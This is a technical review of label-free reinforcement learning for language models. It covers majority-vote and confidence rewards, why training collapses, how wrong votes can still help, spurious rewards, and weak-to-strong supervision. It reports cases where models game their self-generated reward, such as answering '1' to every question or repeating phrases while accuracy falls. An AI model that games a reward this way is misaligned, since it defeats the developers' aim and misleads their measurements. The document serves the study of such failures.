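If the model is choosing between two tokens, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33, so a reward for low entropy is higher for the 90–10 split. Variants measure how far the probabilities of all possible tokens are from being equal ("self-certainty"), or the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. These rewards can score any text, including programs and essays, because they don't require comparing final answers.

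### A fast rise and a sudden fall

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, on three sets of questions: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems mainly from a competition mathematics website. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data.

At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each of the three training sets. On MATH and the older AIME problems, it essentially matched the best result from training on gold labels. On DAPO, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first, but after about 400 to 600 steps the vote-trained model's accuracy peaked and began to fall, while the model trained on gold labels kept improving. The vote-trained model's peak was about 75% of the accuracy that the gold-label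 model eventually reached. The same decline appeared on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

The reward jumped as accuracy fell. When the researchers read the model's solutions, they found essentially random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

A model that always answers "1" earns the highest possible reward, because the vote among its own samples rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. Always being correct would earn the same reward but is much harder to learn. Suppose that the model's most common answer appears in 80% of its samples on easy questions and 25% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average reward is about 0.53. The model could raise this average by getting better at hard mathematics, but always answering "1" would raise its reward to the maximum of 1 on every question, including ones it has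 never seen.

Shafayat's group suspected that harder data brings on collapse sooner, which fits the earlier collapse on DAPO. If so, training with this method would probably also collapse sooner on questions beyond human experts, since those are likely to be hard for the model too.

### How a preference becomes a certainty

Giving the same answer to every question is an extreme case. A majority-vote reward can strengthen a model's preference for a wrong answer on individual questions much earlier.

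Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, let $q_a$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $a$, and $p_a$ the new probability. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_a p_a r_a-\beta\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. This means that $r_a-\beta\log(p_a/q_a)$ has the same value for every answer, which gives

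$$p_a=\frac{q_a\,e^{r_a/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a majority-vote reward, $r_a$ is 1 for the favoured answer and 0 for all the others. The odds of the favoured answer are therefore multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{fav}}}{1-p_{\text{fav}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q_{\text{fav}}}{1-q_{\text{fav}}}.$$

Suppose the right answer in the earlier example is 15, but the model most often answers 12. With $1/\beta=3$, the factor is about 20.

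| Answer | Before | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 50% | 0.5 × 20.1 = 10.04 | 95% |
| 15 (right) | 30% | 0.30 | 3% |
| 9 (wrong) | 20% | 0.20 | 2% |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the chance of a correct answer falls from 30% to 3%. If 12 had been right, accuracy would have risen from 50% to 95%. The right answer stays one and a half times as likely as 9, because the reward treats all the losing answers alike. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding information in this way.

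Cases like this are common on difficult material. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority. *TRUER* (2026) audited a small Qwen model as it trained on MATH-500. Late in training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the other 18% were failures to reward right answers.

A second round, calculated the same way from the new model, makes recovery unlikely. After the first round, there is still about a 60% chance that at least one of 32 samples is right. After the second, each sample has about a 0.15% chance of being right, so the chance that at least one of the 32 is right falls to about 5%. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named for this kind of failure, in which the vote reinforces a mistaken consensus.

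A penalty always measured against the original model would stop the process at 95% in this example. In practice, the penalty is often very weak. Shafayat's group gave it a weight of 0.001, which would make the factor $e^{1000}$. Implementations calculate the penalty differently, so that number is only a rough guide, but a penalty this small would hardly limit where training ends up.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, state this as a theorem about repeated training. They assume that the most frequent answer to a question never changes and that every update makes it more probable. They conclude that its probability approaches 1, and that the remaining probability is eventually multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. The final model gives only the answer that the starting model favoured. The second assumption, as stated, is too weak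 to support this conclusion, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The conclusion holds if each round reaches its optimal solution and the next round's penalty is measured from that solution. The researchers extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also make the starting model's most probable answers more probable.

Zuo and colleagues found that, on AMC, single answers from a trained model were over 20 points more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. If the theorem described every question, training could never beat that vote. So the favoured answer must have changed on many questions, presumably because practice on one question affects the answers to others.

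When He and colleagues removed that influence, the results matched the theorem much more closely. They took 25 maths problems and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each one separately, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong.

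### Every method fails eventually, in its own way

He and colleagues then trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on the whole DAPO set. Majority-vote training again matched or beat training on gold labels early on. Later, accuracy on the test problems fell while the reward kept rising. They also tried four other rewards and varied the sampling temperature (how random the samples are), the batch size for each update, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

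The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers it. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have less than 0.003%.
- The rewards based on average log-probability and on entropy led to repetition. A phrase that the model has just written is easy to predict, so writing it again raises the reward.

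Some of these failures have engineering solutions. Dividing by length, for example, would probably stop the collapse into short answers. But He et al. argue that the eventual decline is a more basic problem, because every reward of this kind comes from the model's own preferences. Their experiments support this for small models on competition mathematics, although testing many settings can't show that no setting would work.

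### Why small datasets avoid collapse

He and colleagues trained on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 questions, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Surprisingly, training was stable with 128 questions or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-question version never collapsed and the 512-question version always did.

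Repeating the data can't be the cause. In 600 steps, the model trained on each of the 32 questions 600 times, but went through the set of 16,384 questions only slightly more than once.

Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation based on their test-time experiment with the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The model soon settles on one answer to each question. All its samples then agree, so none scores above or below average, and training nearly stops. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, so training continues to reward agreement, and the most general way to earn that reward is to give the same answer to every question.

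He and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a model can memorise answers to a few questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They found that the model trained on 32 questions had moved only about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. This fits their hypothesis, but a twofold difference seems small for an all-or-nothing outcome, so the explanation from Shafayat and colleagues probably accounts for at least part of it.

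Small datasets make the method stable without ensuring that the labels are right. When He's group trained the model on 32 questions for which its most frequent answer was almost always wrong, it became confident in the wrong answers, which made matters worse for anyone who wanted answers to those questions. The model still improved on other problems, a puzzling effect that *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also investigates.

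### The starting model matters most

How long a model can train before it collapses depends heavily on the model. He et al. compared two Llama and two Qwen models. The Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps and the Qwen base model within 200. A Qwen model that had already trained on worked reasoning stayed stable throughout.

The Model Collapse Step has been proposed as a test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on gold labels. It is the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with the gold labels, falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more. The test predicted this gain better than checking how often at least one of many samples was correct, and it took less than a fifth of the computation of full training.

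He's group also says that the test needs no gold labels. This seems to conflict with the definition, because computing reward accuracy requires them. A developer might watch for a sudden jump in the reward instead, as in the experiments by Shafayat's group, but that would be a different test. Seven models is also a small sample, and three of them collapsed within eight steps of one another.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that the starting model matters, but they were more pessimistic about the method. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions from mathematics, science, or puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points). Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, on mathematics and science. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science at first but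 collapsed after 500 steps. Training on self-certainty collapsed in every case.

This seems to contradict the gains that Zuo and colleagues reported for general-purpose Qwen and Llama models. The difference may come from the set-up. Zuo's group trained on small test sets and measured accuracy mainly on the same questions, while Rahman's group trained for longer on a larger set and measured accuracy on different questions. Rahman's set-up is closer to what a developer would need to scale up training. However, it also gave the method an advantage, because the researchers used gold labels to remove every question that the model never got right in 16 attempts.

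Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the starting model that would predict success. They expected the failing models to lack variety in their answers, but the Llama models had more variety than the Qwen ones. They found that the models differed in reasoning faithfulness, their term for whether the written steps support the final answer. On mathematics, the Llama models often reached a correct answer through steps that did not justify it, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. They measured faithfulness during training on gold labels, by having another language model judge the reasoning.

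They then tried to repair a Llama base model before reinforcement learning began. They pretrained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Afterwards, majority voting improved its accuracy on problems outside the training set. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect, even after the extra pretraining. The repair is useful, but it reintroduces outside supervision, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

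### Confidence rewards on code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested four confidence rewards on programming, where people often have no complete set of tests. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with training on real test cases.

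The confidence rewards worked well at first. One based on entropy reached 16.6% on a standard set of programming problems after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of training on real tests. None of the four kept its early gains. Self-certainty did worst, with its score falling from about 15% to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, solutions had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and most of the written reasoning had gone. In other runs, three of the rewards instead made solutions grow until they hit the length limit.

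Jin and colleagues also found that training had raised the model's confidence in both right and wrong programs, narrowing the gap in confidence between them. This undermines the reward, which depends on that gap.

A comparison with random rewards casts more doubt on confidence rewards. When allowed longer solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% after training on rewards that had nothing to do with its answers, and at most 14.5% after training on confidence. Some early gains from confidence rewards may therefore have little to do with confidence.

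Adding a KL penalty slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the penalty, the self-certainty model still scored 13.0% at step 80, but the comparison run continued to step 200, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Using confidence rewards as a warm-up for training on real tests didn't help much either. Starting from the self-certainty model at step 50 gave about the same result as starting from scratch, and starting from step 105 gave a worse one.

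Qwen3-4B was an exception. It reached 41.5% with self-certainty as the reward and 34.6% with real tests, and this advantage lasted until training ended at step 105. On a newer set of programming problems, the two rewards did equally well. Jin's group suggests that larger models may cope better with confidence rewards, but a 7-billion-parameter model in the same study collapsed like the small one. The starting model's training seems a more likely explanation than its size. Qwen3-4B might also have declined with more training.

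### Safeguards and what they rely on

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose the stopping point. But this method requires someone to know the answers to the sample problems, and the sample must resemble the questions that matter.

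They also tried taking all the votes from the starting model and keeping those labels fixed. A model can then no longer earn the full reward by answering "1" to everything, because the stored labels differ from question to question. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. This casts doubt on the explanation from Zuo's group, who had credited the constant updating of labels for much of their method's success. However, fixed labels depend entirely on the starting model's most common answers, and wrong labels are never corrected.

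The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, identified without gold labels by choosing the questions with the strongest majorities. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with gold labels. The method assumes that strong agreement is a sign that the answer is right. It also leaves out the hard questions, where developers most need a substitute for expert judgement.

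*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to judge which of two replies is better, using labels that combine the model's current votes with the average of its past labels. If the votes lean slightly towards the first reply but earlier labels leaned strongly towards the second, the label stays with the second. On five tests of reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% before training, 71.7% with majority voting, 72.2% with the averaged labels and 72.5% with human labels. Adding a reward for giving similar reasons raised the average to 73.5%. Averaging the labels protects against sudden swings, but it also gives lasting weight to the model's early labels, which would slow the correction of an early mistake.

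*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased versions of a question and also describes a way to separate the reward from the model being trained. Rephrasing helps if a mistake depends on the wording, but it would not remove a misconception that persists across wordings.

Several methods are meant to distinguish correct majority answers from wrong ones. *RESTRAIN* uses all the sampled answers instead of only the most common one, and penalises overconfident solutions and questions with little agreement. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires a stronger consensus before it rewards an answer, and also marks some answers as wrong. Both should help when the model's samples disagree, but less when nearly all of them make the same mistake.

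*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote with a network of agreements between solutions, in which a correct minority can beat a larger incorrect group if its support passes a threshold. Across 42 combinations of models and tests, the method gained 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting. It also took less than half as many steps to reach the accuracy at which voting levelled off. The improvement in final accuracy over voting is small, and a minority below the threshold still loses.

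*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) bases the reward on a solution's intermediate steps. At each step, it measures which final answer the model finds most probable. Correct solutions tend to settle on their own answer early and stay with it, while incorrect ones waver, so the method rewards steadiness. On MATH-500, a small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, compared with 51.8% when trained with gold labels. The method relies on wrong reasoning being unsteady, which is plausible for calculation errors but less so for a mistaken belief that shapes the solution from the start.

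A safeguard can also use evidence other than the model's preferences. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from one round to the next, and uses an outside tool to check answers before they influence the reward. This check can overturn even a large majority, but only if a tool can verify the answer.

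## Why can wrong majority votes still improve a model?

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with a majority-vote reward, the accuracy of its majority vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 problems. If training treated each question separately, a majority-vote reward could never turn a wrong majority into a right one.

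Wrong majority votes can still improve a model partly because a wrong pseudo-label can produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose three of ten samples give the same wrong answer, and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but those seven samples still correctly get zero reward. This limits the damage on that question but doesn't make the right answer more likely, so any such improvement has to come from training on other questions.

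### How errors can cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang, October 2026) explains how wrong majority votes could still improve a model. It is the most developed reply to the objection that training on majority votes only makes a model agree with itself.

Training handles questions in batches. For each question $x_i$, the model samples several answers $y_{ij}$, and the training procedure computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that the better-rewarded answers become more likely:

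$$g_i=\sum_j (r_{ij}-\bar r_i)\,\nabla\log p(y_{ij}\mid x_i).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is an answer's reward and $\bar r_i$ is the average reward for that question. The procedure adds up the gradients for the whole batch and adjusts the parameters in the direction of the sum. All questions share the same parameters, so the model's output on each question changes mostly because of the other questions in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

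A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own question. In the first batch of their main run, Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions that had a wrong majority but at least one right answer among the samples. They estimated that the update from the whole batch would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them.

When the majority is right, the vote and the gold label give identical rewards. The two updates differ only because of questions with a wrong majority, and Wilson and colleagues split the resulting update into two parts:

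$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold-label update that is missing from the voting update. It mostly acts like a smaller step size. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part of the voting update perpendicular to the gold-label update, and it moves the model in a direction the gold labels would not.

Their second proposition gives the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, $R_\perp$:

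$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The batch contains $B$ questions, and the majority vote is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of them. For a single question, $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways error and $s_g$ is the typical size of the gold gradient. The most important quantity is the error coherence, $\rho_e$, which measures how much the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they all point the same way. $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the gold gradients.

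As the batch grows, misdirection falls towards zero if the errors are unrelated, however many labels are wrong, but levels off at $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ if the errors share a direction.

Suppose a batch has 256 questions and 30% of them (about 77) have wrong labels. Suppose also that every gold gradient has length 1 and points the same way, so the signal has length 256, and that each wrong label adds an error of length 1 at right angles to the signal. If the errors are unrelated, they add up like steps in random directions, to about $\sqrt{77}\approx 8.8$, or 3% of the signal. If they all point in one direction, they add up to 77, or 30% of the signal.

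Real gold gradients are much less aligned. Their average coherence in the main model was about 0.02, so the signal is weaker and the errors cancel less completely. Putting that value into the formula, with errors and gold gradients of equal size, gives the following misdirection:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors as coherent as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 35% |
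| 2,560 | 8% | 31% |

### Measurements on five models

To compare rewards, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for each sampled answer to a set of maths problems, so that they could recompute the update under any reward without drawing new samples. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

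Even two gold-label updates differ if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions in half and computed three cosines between updates from opposite halves: vote against gold ($X$), gold against gold ($Y$) and vote against vote ($Z$). The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ corrects for the noise from the limited number of questions and estimates how well the vote and gold updates would agree in a very large batch.

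| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

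On average, voting pushed all five models in the same direction as gold labels. An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine cannot. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were about as unrelated to one another as gradients from a random reward, while the gradients from gold labels were 30 to 60 times as coherent.

These comparisons leave out questions whose samples were all right or all wrong, because gold labels produce no gradient on them. The vote doesn't produce one either when all the samples are right, but when they are all wrong, it may still reward one of the wrong answers. This will often happen on questions beyond a model's ability. When Wilson and colleagues put the excluded questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected agreement was still 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 43% to 75% of the gold update. A harder set of questions might therefore need much larger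 batches.

They also deliberately corrupted gold labels in experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their coherence. One version flipped rewards at random. The other flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected agreement with gold, random flips | Corrected agreement with gold, flips by length |
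|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If each reward $r$ flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. Training subtracts the average reward, which removes the added $\varepsilon$ and leaves the original update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large and points the same way. The length rule instead teaches the model to prefer short answers on every question.

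Coherent errors do damage only if they are also large compared with the signal. An off-the-shelf reward model had slightly more coherent errors than the length rule, yet its corrected agreement was 0.982.

### From one update to a whole run

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. They tested the model trained on votes on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), about three times the rate at which majorities switch from wrong to right through resampling alone. Only three of the 68 majorities that started right became wrong.

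This is good evidence that training on some questions can correct the model's majority answer to others, although gold labels still did better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 0.747 to 0.772 after training on majority votes and to 0.845 after training on gold labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points with majority votes and 26 with gold labels. Majority votes therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gold-label gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the majority answer, which means that they mostly trained this model to give its majority answer more reliably.

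If misdirection in individual steps caused this gap, larger batches should have reduced it, but doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close it. The errors may instead accumulate across steps. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated.

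Wilson and colleagues also found that labels should come from the current model. At step 20, votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as new votes, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, while new votes delivered 98%. Shafayat's group got about the same accuracy with fixed labels in their experiment, but the two results need not conflict, because a smaller update in roughly the right direction may only slow learning.

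### Training only on wrong votes

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions for which the most common answer across 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, they took majority votes over eight samples. One or two of these majority votes were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

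They also extended their experiment with confidence rewards on single problems, this time using six on which the model's most confident sample was usually wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right, but they were probably among the easiest to fix. The model's most confident samples for those two were usually right, so they had also gone from wrong to right when the researchers trained on them directly.

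Error coherence may explain part of this. Wilson and colleagues found that, on the questions with wrong majorities that they measured, the gradients from voting still shared a common direction, but the errors in those gradients did not. Solutions that reach a wrong majority answer may still be better than the rest in general ways, such as staying on topic and finishing with a readable answer. At the start of Wilson's main runs, a program could extract an answer from only 67% of the model's solutions. Both rewards were zero for the other 33%, so they probably agreed partly because both trained the model to finish properly.

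Wilson and colleagues would also expect cancellation to fail in the experiment by He and colleagues, because it used the same 32 questions at every step. He and colleagues prefer their hypothesis about memorising small datasets. That hypothesis would explain why the model did not get worse, but not why it improved.

### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the original puzzle, with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

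| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The gold answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| The majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from gold labels, so a large gain from voting is weak evidence that this model learned anything from the votes. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried Zuo's method on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family, whereas Zuo's group had reported gains on Llama and Mistral models too.

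Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before this training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code, and those solutions were much more accurate than the others. After training with any of the weak or meaningless rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its solutions. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

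A random reward can strengthen a habit, even though it should push equally in all directions. In the revised version of their work, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 20% limit, where random rewards tend to push a token back when its probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%. A token at 85% cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so random rewards push it back only after a fall. As a result, tokens that were already likely gain on average.

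Wu and colleagues think the model mostly recovers memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark from May 2025, released after the Qwen model, both scored zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) pursues the same hypothesis, that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

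They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training text. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the Qwen model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems got longer. This tested wrong votes directly on problems the model could not have memorised, and it suggests that He's result may not extend to such problems. He's group measured improvement on AIME 2024 and AMC, which Qwen2.5 had partly memorised, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

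However, the arithmetic result does not refute the account based on cancelling errors. The second proposition limits how much errors can misdirect the model, but not how much they can shrink the useful signal. Labels that are wrong on every question could therefore reduce that signal to almost nothing even if their errors were unrelated, whereas ordinary voting mixes wrong labels with right ones.

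Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat prompt format made the Qwen base models much worse. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only restored the accuracy it already had without that format.

Researchers have not settled which explanation matters most. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, notes that the effect of clipping may be too small to carry a signal and that random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version had already trained on 5 billion more tokens, and the outcomes differed, so what a model already knows must affect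 the result.

In *TR-ICRL* (2026), the model's parameters don't change. The model reads reward messages in its prompt and tries again. Even meaningless messages worked better than none, perhaps because telling a model it is wrong makes it reconsider a hard question. Messages based on the majority vote worked better still.

None of these explanations accounts for Wilson's gradient measurements. The update from a random reward had almost no relation to the gold update at any batch size, while the update from voting matched it, including on two Llama models. The training results are more vulnerable to these explanations, because Wilson's full runs used only a Qwen model and measured the 13 repaired majorities on MATH-500. Wilson and colleagues found almost none of the test problems in their own training set, but the problems may have appeared in the pretraining text. The model could therefore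 have made some of the repairs by recalling answers it had seen. That would still count as elicitation, but it would not help with a problem that nobody has solved.

### Where the cancellation stops

Wilson and colleagues expect gold labels to have the largest advantage when many questions share a misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors build up. A repeated question produces an error similar to its earlier one, so the two don't cancel. Zuo's group trained on MATH-500 ten times and on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 eighty times. The explanation that errors cancel is therefore weaker in the setting that produced the puzzling result.

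Long runs are another problem. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps and reported results at step 20, because the model's answers became much more varied after step 15 and harder to extract. In the experiments where voting collapsed, the collapse often took hundreds of steps. Over the steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the total error grew more slowly than the total gold signal. If that trend continued, voting would become safer with time. But large datasets usually lead to collapse, where voting rewards the same answer to every question. That error is about as coherent as an error can be, so the trend must eventually break.

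More samples would not fix an error that the samples share, because they only make the model's most likely answer more certain to win the vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how badly a model trained on votes can do, and that limit gets worse as the model's most likely answer is wrong on a larger share of questions. This is compatible with the finding that the error rate hardly matters, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the errors all push the model in the same direction. They add that nobody can generally identify these wrong answers without outside supervision, since a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

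### Are experts' questions likely to have shared errors?

Competition mathematics is a favourable case for errors to cancel out, because a mistake in a geometry problem has little to do with a mistake in a counting problem, and each problem has its own numerical answer. Wilson and colleagues measured error coherence only on mathematics.

In many expert fields, one mistaken belief affects many questions. An outdated treatment guideline would lead to wrong answers about every patient it covers, and a badly calibrated instrument would bias every result that depends on it. Similarly, most of the errors in the telephone transcripts used in speech recognition came from a single script that expanded contractions. A model trained on a field's publications has probably learned the field's shared mistakes too. Its errors on questions that experts cannot answer are therefore likely to be more coherent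 than its errors on school competition questions, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Even a modest amount of shared error could be harmful. In the simple case of 256 questions, suppose half of the 77 wrong labels come from one misconception and the rest are unrelated. Misdirection is then only about 15%, and the update's cosine similarity with the gold update is about 0.99. The model would improve on most questions, and its average score would probably rise. But every batch would also push it further towards the misconception, with little to push it back. High average agreement with gold labels does not prevent harm on the questions where errors are shared.

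A developer could look for this by collecting gold labels on a few hundred questions from the field and repeating Wilson's measurements, which used 151 to 636 usable questions per model. The labels could not come from the experts' current opinion, because if the experts share the model's misconception, their labels will match its votes and the measured error on those questions will be zero.

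## Does training on questions people can check carry over to questions they cannot?

Training on majority votes needs no human labels, but most developers have some. If the labels cover every question but come from people who are often wrong, developers can hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model comes to outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on. If the labels are reliable but cover only the easier questions, developers can hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, in which what the model learns from those questions carries over to harder ones.

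### A small model in place of the human

If a model knew more than every available expert, nobody could score an experiment on supervising it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore studied an analogy, with a small language model in the human's place and a large one as the model to supervise. The group worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns had earlier led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search. Their procedure has three steps:

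1. Fine-tune the small model, the supervisor, on gold labels for half of the data, and have it label the other half.
2. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

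In one of their side experiments with image classifiers, the supervisor was AlexNet, which named the object in a photograph correctly 56.6% of the time. A newer model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on gold labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet and the model trained on gold labels, a PGR of about 42%.

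PGR does not account for what the student could do before training. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student already scores 75% from prompting alone. Training that changes nothing would then give a PGR of 75%.

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the supervisor's labels |
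|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some pairs close in size |
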